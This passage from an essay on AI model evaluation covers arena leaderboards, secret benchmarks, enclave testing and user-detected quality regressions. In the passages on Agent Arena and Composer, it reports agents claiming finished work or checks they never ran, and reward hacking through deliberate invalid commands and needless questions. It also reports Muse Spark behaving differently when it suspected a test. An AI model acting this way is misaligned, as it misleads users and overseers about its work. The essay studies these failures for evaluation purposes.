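Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of two million head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models, to argue that the arena's practices favoured large companies in general. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, and they disclosed this. The arena's operator also has interests to protect, as it has since become a business, Arena, and announced $150 million in investor funding.

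"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing on Chatbot Arena. A company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, see the scores and publish only the one it preferred. The paper counts 27 such versions from Meta in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Every rating depends partly on which prompts and voters a model got, so the highest of 27 ratings probably belongs to a version that got favorable ones. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by secretly entering the same small model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

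Arena's *Our response* objected that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was only noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. The benefit here was small, since a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes under the rating formula.

It is less clear how much a company could gain from testing many private versions. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper reports the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the gain depended on how widely the simulated versions varied, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

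Arena's figure is believable for versions of equal quality. By a rough calculation from the rating formula, the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points above its true rating after 3,000 votes each, and new votes would gradually remove that advantage. If the versions differ in quality, the gain can be much larger, but it will last because the company has found a version that voters prefer. Arena's operators defend this use of private testing, and The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if it helps companies build models that millions of people prefer.

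That defence works only if the company releases the version it tested and the arena's voters want what the buyer wants. Singh and colleagues have some evidence on the second condition. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received less than 30%. They then trained versions of one model with different amounts of arena data. Raising the arena's share of the training mix from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits for other tasks.

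Arena pointed out that an LLM judge graded ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. But the pattern should still concern buyers, because companies with more arena data can prepare better for that test, much as they can by training on multiple-choice questions.

### What Arena has changed

Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. It keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 had quietly stopped appearing while only 47 were officially retired. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has adjusted ratings for how often each model appears since July 2025. Since September 2025, models that companies tested anonymously before release carry a "preliminary" label until they have enough new votes, which should correct for lucky scores.

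Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also deals with the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model.

Companies can still test several private versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time. Arena has done neither, so outsiders can't tell how many versions a company tested to get a model's rating.

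The votes need correcting too. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary conversations. It found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier replies came from the same developer's models. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

### From votes to behaviour

Votes are a poor fit for agents, which may work for an hour and produce a folder of files. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which is close to a live experiment open to any model. Its software assigns a model to each session at random, and users get on with their own work. At launch, Arena combined five signals:

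- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

For each of the five signals, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with one chosen at random from all the models being compared. It averages the five estimates. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks, including about 28,000 that involved writing code.

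Two of the five signals had the same flaw. The score for fixing mistakes counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made one mistake and didn't fix it would score zero. Arena changed the score in September 2026 so that getting things right the first time counts. In October, it made a similar change to the score for failed commands, and many models changed position in that ranking. Arena deserves credit for explaining these changes publicly. A company that measures live results privately could make the same mistake for months without anyone outside noticing.

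### Pleasing the user

Even a well-designed signal can reward a model for pleasing the user instead of doing the work. Arena reports that agents occasionally present a job as complete when part of it is unfinished, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may click the approval button. In October 2026, Arena published a study of 27 models in 90,000 sessions and found that even leading models sometimes claim to have run checks that they never ran.

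The Keep Rate has a similar weakness. Code may stay in a project because it is good or because nobody has looked at it again, and a security hole can survive for years. This is one reason to combine live results with reviews like METR's, in which an expert reads the code.

The problem gets worse when a company trains a model on the signals, as Cursor does with Composer, its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training that turns users' behaviour into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. In a live experiment with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and responses came 10.3% faster.

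Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example where Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when a task looked likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses that contained edits fell sharply before Cursor changed the reward.

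Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This is persuasive for faults that users can see, such as an agent that keeps asking needless questions, but much less so for hidden ones. Cursor noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, which served as a guardrail metric.

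### Small teams and new models

Few teams have enough users for a sensitive live experiment. Suppose 20 programmers each accept 30 changes from an agent every working day, or 600 in total. At the sample sizes calculated earlier, they would need almost four years to detect a 0.3-point difference in how much code they keep, and about two and a half weeks to detect a 2.6-point difference. Both estimates are too low, because 30 changes accepted by one person on one project provide less information than 30 accepted by different people.

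The results also come late. A company can't measure whether code survives for a month until a month has passed, and by then users have relied on a model that might be worse than the old one. Cursor therefore runs each new version of Composer through its offline tests, including CursorBench, before any user receives it. A company can use live experiments to correct its offline tests, but it still needs those tests as the first check on an unfamiliar model.

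When a model reaches users, its results depend partly on the harness. Heule and Katz explain that when Cursor has early access to a new model, it spends weeks adapting its harness to that model. For example, OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Either company's models can use the other method, but they make more mistakes and use more reasoning when they do. If a company compares a new model with an old one before adapting its harness, it may reject the better model.

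A result that reflects both the model and Cursor's harness is useful to someone who plans to use the model in Cursor, because they will get both. It is less helpful to a company that will run the model in its own software. An experiment could separate the effects of the model and the harness by randomly varying the model and parts of the harness. Arena designed Agent Arena's method to do this, but at launch it varied only the main model.

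A small team can use METR's method instead. It could give two candidate models the same 20 old requests, mix the results with the changes colleagues originally made, and ask reviewers which ones they would merge, taking the same precautions as in a blind comparison of reports. METR's models couldn't revise their work after review, but the team's own agents will be able to, so reviewers should also be able to ask for one round of revisions.

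## Does keeping a test secret keep it trustworthy?

The main argument for secret tests is that no company can train a model on answers that have never left the test owner's computers. This is a good argument, but secrecy is hard to maintain once testing begins, because the owner has to show the questions to the model. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find and fix. OpenAI's reviewers could find that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken, and other researchers could repair it, because the tasks were public. If a secret test has as many faults, only its owner can find them, and the owner may have reasons not to look closely.

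### How a secret test leaks

Most teams use commercial models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the model company's computers. Each request contains the full question, so the company could store every question and later train on it, deliberately or by accident. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with school exams, where a student has a limited memory and is unlikely to pass the questions on.

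According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), contracts and promises not to keep logs have long protected secret test questions, but the test's owner has to trust the company to honor them. Terms for storing prompts and training on them can differ between accounts and change over time, so a team should read the terms for its own account before sending anything.

An API request usually reveals the question but not the answer. In the billing example, the model receives the support worker's message and the old code, while the tests and the real fix stay with the team. Using an LLM judge is riskier because the team often sends it the reference solution and the marking criteria as well. To reduce this risk, the team can run an open-weight model on its own machines as the judge.

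People can also leak a test. Employees and contractors who write or grade the tasks know what is in them, and some may do similar work for AI companies. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that a firm that sells training data and also runs secret tests may use similar questions for both. Its customers would then train their models on questions like those in the test, even though nobody had copied the test itself.

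Other tasks, such as those in the genomics benchmark and FrontierCode, were never fully secret because their sources are public. Agents with web access have found benchmark answers during tests, so keeping the task file private is not enough.

Even a test that never leaks can give inflated scores if a team uses it repeatedly. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its instructions on 100 private tasks, and each version has a 60% chance of passing any task. The highest score will be about 69% on average, although no version is better than the others. The team can avoid this inflation by choosing a version on one set of tasks and measuring it on a second, unused set.

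### What the saturation study found

One study appears to weaken the case for secret tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, which it defines as the point where the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and it advises benchmark creators not to rely on hidden test sets alone.

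To measure saturation, they take the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, and divide it by the standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Because the index uses the highest score so far as the ceiling, a benchmark on which all the leading models do equally badly also gets a high index.

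The figure of 29 is much less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues count tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 85%. The usual standard error for that gap is 2.3 points, which gives an index of about 0.01, so the benchmark still separates the models well. But Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of tasks, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. The 400 tasks then count as 20, the standard error rises to 10.4 points and the index becomes 0.79. When they tried the full counts instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

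The comparison between public and private benchmarks is weaker still, because only four of the 60 were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, it would have fallen short of the usual standard for statistical significance. There is about a 7% chance of that result if private benchmarks are as likely to be saturated as the whole group. The study also examined each benchmark's scores at only one point in time, so it did not directly measure how fast they saturated. It therefore provides little evidence either way on whether secrecy slows saturation.

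Saturation does not prove that a test has leaked. The leading models may all have learned to do the task, or the test may be too small or too easy to reveal the remaining differences between them. Companies can also prepare their models for a familiar format without seeing the questions. A leak can hide saturation, because if only one company's model was trained on the answers, its score will pull away from the others.

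Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and size predicted saturation more consistently than secrecy did. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts tended to be less saturated than others of similar age. An owner who wants a test to stay useful should therefore put effort into writing hard, well-made tasks as well as hiding them.

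### When a model recognises a test

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, compares public and secret tests more directly. The tests cover the model's behaviour, such as whether it lies or flatters. Meta used a language model to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for even vague hints that it suspected it was being tested. According to the report's summary, such hints appeared in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. A later section, which also gives the results for each test, puts the figures at 17.6% and 1.0%.

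| What the test checks | Status | Samples with signs of suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Lying, in one exchange (DeceptionBench) | Public | 35.8% |
| Lying, over several exchanges (DeceptionBench) | Public | 35.6% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Public | 12.0% |
| Declining to answer unanswerable questions | Public | 8.5% |
| Admitting that an image is missing | Public | 7.0% |
| Obeying the right instruction when several conflict | Public | 6.8% |
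| Working out an unclear request | Internal | 2.2% |
| Seeing what a user really needs | Internal | 0.4% |
| Flattering the user | Internal | 0.2% |

The 17.6% is the unweighted average of the six public rows, and the two DeceptionBench rows account for much of it. Without them the average is 8.6%, which is still far above the figure for any of the internal tests.

Meta suggests two explanations. Muse Spark's training data may have included public discussions of the tests, or the internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic. The second explanation is plausible because the public and internal tests check different things. A prompt that orders a model to lie looks like a test even to someone who has never seen it, while an unclear request looks like an ordinary conversation.

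The figures therefore don't show that the public benchmarks were contaminated. A model that recognises a benchmark may not know its answers. Meta found a clearer sign of contamination on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Its researchers read the records of the models' work and saw that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to be recalling winning solutions.

A model that recognises a test can still distort the result by behaving differently. On the missing-image test, Muse Spark made up an answer in 14% of the samples where it showed suspicion that it was being tested and 32% of the others. Meta found significant differences on two other public tests, but warns that something else about those samples could explain the differences. This mainly matters for tests of honesty or safety, because a model that suspects it is taking a coding test still has to write code that works.

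### Who owns the test

Bansal and Maini worry more about who owns secret tests than about leaks. Their main example is Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies and also runs a private leaderboard called SEAL. Its website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers, and it ranked its customers' models. Such a firm has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its clients, and outsiders can't see the questions. Cursor and Cognition, which test their own models, have an even more direct interest in the results.

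Bansal and Maini also argue that an evaluator can favour its customers without meaning to. If the same people write a model's training examples and later grade its answers, they will probably prefer answers that resemble their own. The researchers simulated this with two imaginary firms, Alpha and Beta, using GPT-4o in place of Alpha's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Beta's. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. The two trained models then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both judged the answers.

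| Judge | Preferred the model trained on Alpha's data | Preferred the model trained on Beta's data |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

When the researchers converted these votes into ratings like those in a preference arena, the model trained on Beta's data was 7 points behind on Alpha's leaderboard and 81 points ahead on Beta's.

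The experiment shows that the two judges disagreed, each leaning towards its own model, but it can't show how biased either one was. Bansal and Maini report a bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes divided by different totals, so they don't show that one judge was more biased. If the model trained on Beta's data was much better, Claude may have been a fair judge and GPT-4o the only biased one. Human graders may also favour their own style less than language models do.

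A private evaluator could reply that its customers compete with one another, so favouring one would risk losing the rest. It could add that unseen questions and expert graders are expensive, and that the companies with the most interest in good tests are the obvious ones to pay for them. Secret questions also make it harder for those companies to tune their models to the test. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate favouritism, but it doesn't address the graders' taste, which can affect a ranking even if everyone is honest.

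Bansal and Maini want evaluators to publicly disclose their financial ties and to separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests, as financial firms separate departments with conflicting interests. An evaluator could also have graders who have never written training data regrade a sample of the answers. If the ranking changes, the original graders' taste is probably part of the reason.

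### Opening part of the test

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken*, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring rules secret while publishing an account of what the test measures, with evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, works this way. Its owner guards the live questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

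This would help outsiders judge whether a test is relevant to their work, but someone would still have to read the tasks to catch most of the faults that OpenAI's auditors found, such as the unfair Pylint test.

The owner can publish a sample of the tasks, as OpenAI did with GDPval. The sample has to be random, because an owner who picks the tasks will pick good ones. An outside auditor can also read some of the secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of faults. If the auditor checks 50 random tasks and finds nothing wrong, probably fewer than 6% of all the secret tasks are faulty. The auditor should also check the grader's verdicts, and ideally someone other than the test's owner should pay for the audit.

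Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage from any leak. But *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, argues mathematically that new examples of the same few kinds of task are not enough. The paper considers an evaluator that draws some kinds of task from a hidden pool in each round and reveals them with the scores. In the first round, a company that can't predict the draw does best by improving its model broadly. Over later rounds, it learns what the evaluator tends to test and can specialise in that.

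The researchers calculate how far the resulting model could fall short of the one that would serve the public best. After *t* rounds, the shortfall is at most

4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

*N* is the number of kinds of task that matter to the public, and *B* is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any one of them. With 1,000 kinds of task, ten revealed per round and scores out of 100, the shortfall could reach 19 points after five rounds and 36 after ten. These are upper limits, and the real loss could be much smaller. An evaluator that reveals only the scores should also give away less. Drawing more tasks in each round makes the scores steadier but lets the company learn faster. The researchers propose to keep adding kinds of task that the test has been missing.

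### Testing inside an encrypted machine

None of these remedies stops a model company from reading the questions sent through its API. The test's owner can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by downloading it and running it privately. Companies with closed models rarely share the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because the weights are extremely valuable.

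Chandran, Sitaram and colleagues, in *TRUCE* (2024), describe several ways to run a test while keeping both the test and the model private. The developer and the test's owner can give the model and the test to a third party they both trust, which runs the test and reports the result. Without such a party, they can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The researchers found that the enclave added a negligible amount of computing. Purely cryptographic methods need more, but the researchers consider the amount manageable.

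In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class, meaning that neither side could see the other's material. As Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. AVERI, an institute that works on checking AI evaluations, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts about harmful content. The method works as follows:

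1. The model's owner supplies a mock version of the model, so that the evaluator can write its test software without the real one.
2. One side rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special powers over it.
3. The computer's processor produces a fingerprint of each layer of software in the enclave and signs the list with a secret key built into the chip. Both sides compare the fingerprints with those of the public code they expect, and stop if anything differs.
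4. Each side sends its material to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave runs only code that both have approved. Either side may black out secret parts of its code, but those parts can use only a list of permitted operations, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the overall results to the evaluator, and then the two sides shut it down. The chip destroys the key to the encrypted memory.

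This is a big advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that trial used only public material. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test was a five-row sample of a biology dataset. The run took under two hours once everything was set up, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

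The enclave still requires some trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer could defeat the protection if they worked together, and that a flaw in the enclave's software could expose the data. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators had to rely on the chip manufacturers' independence from Google. That is reasonable, but using a rival's cloud would have been more convincing.

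Double-blind testing also doesn't solve several of the earlier problems. It can't improve a bad question or remove an evaluator's bias. If only overall results come out, nobody can read the model's failures to find out whether the test was at fault. The enclave doesn't by itself prove that the weights inside are the ones customers will use, which was the problem with Llama 4 in the arena. The pilot tested how a small model responds to sensitive prompts, and it would be much harder to seal a coding agent inside the enclave if it needs a harness, a large codebase and perhaps the internet.

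### An experiment that could settle it

Supporters and critics of secret tests mostly argue from separate examples, because nobody has compared enough public and secret tests that were otherwise alike. A group of evaluators could make that comparison by writing 900 tasks together and randomly dividing them into three sets of 300. They would publish the first set with its solutions. They would keep the second secret but run it through ordinary APIs on each new model a company released. They would keep the third secret and unused for two years, then run it on old and new models in the same week.

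The random division would make the sets about equally hard, so honest improvement should raise scores by about the same amount on all three. Suppose the results looked like this:

| | Published tasks | Secret tasks sent through APIs | Locked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New model | 78% | 71% | 70% |

Publishing the tasks would have inflated the new model's score by 8 points, and sending them through APIs by at most 1, which would be strong evidence that secrecy works. If the score on the tasks sent through APIs were 77% instead, a test would lose most of its protection the first time anyone used it, and double-blind testing would be worth the trouble. If all three scores were close to 78%, secrecy would have achieved very little. Detecting smaller effects would require more tasks, and the published set would have to become popular enough to spread across the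 web as real benchmarks do.

The same experiment could also measure how secrecy affects the number of faults left in a test. During the two years, anyone could report faults in the published tasks, while only the owners could look for faults in the secret ones. Independent reviewers would then read all 900 tasks and count the faults that remained in each set.

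## Can people tell from use whether a model is better or worse?

Someone who judges a model by using it for their own work avoids the problems of leaked questions and biased evaluators, but has to trust their own judgment. In an experiment by METR, experienced programmers spent many hours working with AI and still misjudged whether it was saving them time. Yet in 2025 and 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude noticed real faults that the company's own tests had missed.

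### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR ran the experiment between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because the draw came after they had listed the tasks, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

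The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% more time to 39% more, so the true slowdown may have been very small. Even if AI added only 2% to the time, the programmers' estimate was still 22 points too optimistic.

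The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to see because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A programmer can compare the actual time only with a guess at how long the task would have taken otherwise.

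AI may also have made the time feel shorter. In the 74 screen recordings the researchers analysed in detail, programmers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, which is a benefit but easy to mistake for speed.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from these results. Programmers who know a project thoroughly have less to gain from AI than newcomers do, and the models tested are now long out of date.

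### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Participants also often worked on something else while an agent was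 running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

If the missing tasks are those where AI saves the most time, the real benefit is larger than the measured one. METR therefore thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

This is a reasonable conclusion, although it depends partly on what programmers told METR, and the first trial showed how wrong such reports can be. People held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, and such expectations had been wrong before. But it's much harder to misjudge the difference between two hours and 20 hours than a difference of 20%.

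### What 349 workers reported

METR also surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. In the results, published in May, METR (2026) distinguishes speed from value. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but the dashboard may have little value if the researcher didn't need it.

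The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR had meant two of the value questions to be roughly equivalent, but people answered them noticeably differently.

Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be true, because they came from different people and one measured value while the other measured speed. The highest claims look doubtful. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

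Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected, or overcorrected, for people's usual optimism.

The trials and the survey all compare AI with no AI, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people can compare two models. Someone who switches models writes prompts and checks output with both, so the feeling that AI makes work easier should affect their judgment of both about equally. But two good models usually differ much less from each other than either does from having no AI. For example, Simon Willison's pace didn't change when he lost access to Claude Opus 4.5 and went back to an older model.

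### The Claude faults of August 2025

Complaints about a product that has changed without notice are a more direct test of whether users can detect a difference. In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* eventually confirmed that three faults had affected the service:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers.
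- From 25 August, some models occasionally chose very unlikely words, so an English answer might suddenly contain Thai.
- Also from 25 August, a fault in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips sometimes made a model overlook the most probable next word.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

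The timing of the complaints suggests that users noticed something real. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests spread the fault, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, although users had no way of knowing about the change. Anthropic didn't connect the complaints to the change at the time.

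The complaints from early August are less convincing, because so few requests went to the wrong server. A few users were badly affected, since anyone sent there once was likely to be sent there again. But many of the others who complained that month were probably reacting to something else. Anthropic says it couldn't distinguish the early reports from the normal variation in feedback.

Anthropic at first acknowledged only a 56.5-hour fault in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought even this was notable, because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

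### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium | The model reasoned less unless users changed the setting |
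| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | The model forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself |
| 16 to 20 April | Anthropic told the model to keep its messages short | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic began investigating the problems in early March, but at first neither its employees' use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced them. Some employees were using a different version from the public one. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the second fault in most sessions. The instruction to write short messages had passed weeks of testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations.

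Users were therefore right that the product had become worse. Some described the fault accurately when they reported forgetfulness and repetition, which one would expect from a model that keeps losing its reasoning. But anyone who concluded that Anthropic had replaced or damaged the model itself was wrong, because the same models worked normally through the API.

The effort change is weaker evidence that people can notice a decline, because Claude Code displayed a message about it and some users may have complained because they knew about the change. Others missed the message. One programmer wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that they learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work.

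Anthropic's explanation may also be incomplete. It doesn't address another complaint reported by InfoQ (2026), that Claude Code passes parts of a job to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect. Users can see this only in detailed logs.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The most thorough complaint came from a team working on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, filed the complaint and Ben Vanik analysed the data. Vanik's analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (individual actions such as reading or editing a file).

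| | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These figures come from logs, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. They show that Claude Code behaved very differently in Vanik's work in March than in early February, and that he had to intervene more often, but they don't show what caused the change.

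One possible cause is that the work itself changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of the compiler. In early March, he ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. The earlier period is also a weak baseline. Judging by the percentages in the table, it contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in March, and files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second. Most of Vanik's logs from January were lost.

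Another of Vanik's figures is harder to interpret. He wrote a small program that stopped Claude from abandoning unfinished work, and it intervened 173 times after 8 March but never before. He describes the program as a response to the new behaviour, so it may not have been running earlier. If it wasn't, the lack of earlier interventions isn't evidence that Claude's behaviour changed.

Vanik concluded that Anthropic had reduced the amount of reasoning and then hidden the evidence. Claude Code had stopped storing the reasoning text in its logs, so he estimated the text's length from a coded signature stored there. By this estimate, the typical length had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

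Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that hiding the text affected only the display. He suggested that two other changes had shortened the reasoning. On 9 February, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it lowered the default effort. Only the first change was early enough to explain the drop in February. The audit's author answered that he had switched that feature off and set the effort to its maximum, so neither change should have affected him.

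Anthropic's later account confirmed that the lower default effort had been a mistake, but none of the three changes it describes dates from February. Vanik may have found a fault that Anthropic never explained, or his figures may mostly reflect his new way of working.

Vanik's data provide little support for another of his conclusions, that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Users had reported that Claude was worst during American working hours, but in his logs after 8 March, the estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside those hours. He took low figures at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time as signs of heavy load, but a few of the 24 hourly averages would be low even if load had no effect.

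### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

Other complaints remained unclear even after researchers investigated them. In the spring and summer of 2023, many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had gotten worse, and OpenAI denied it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions on several tasks, and many people took the results as proof that the users were right.

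In one task, GPT-4 had to say whether a number was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the researchers had used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime and the June version nearly always guessed that it wasn't, so neither was any good at the task.

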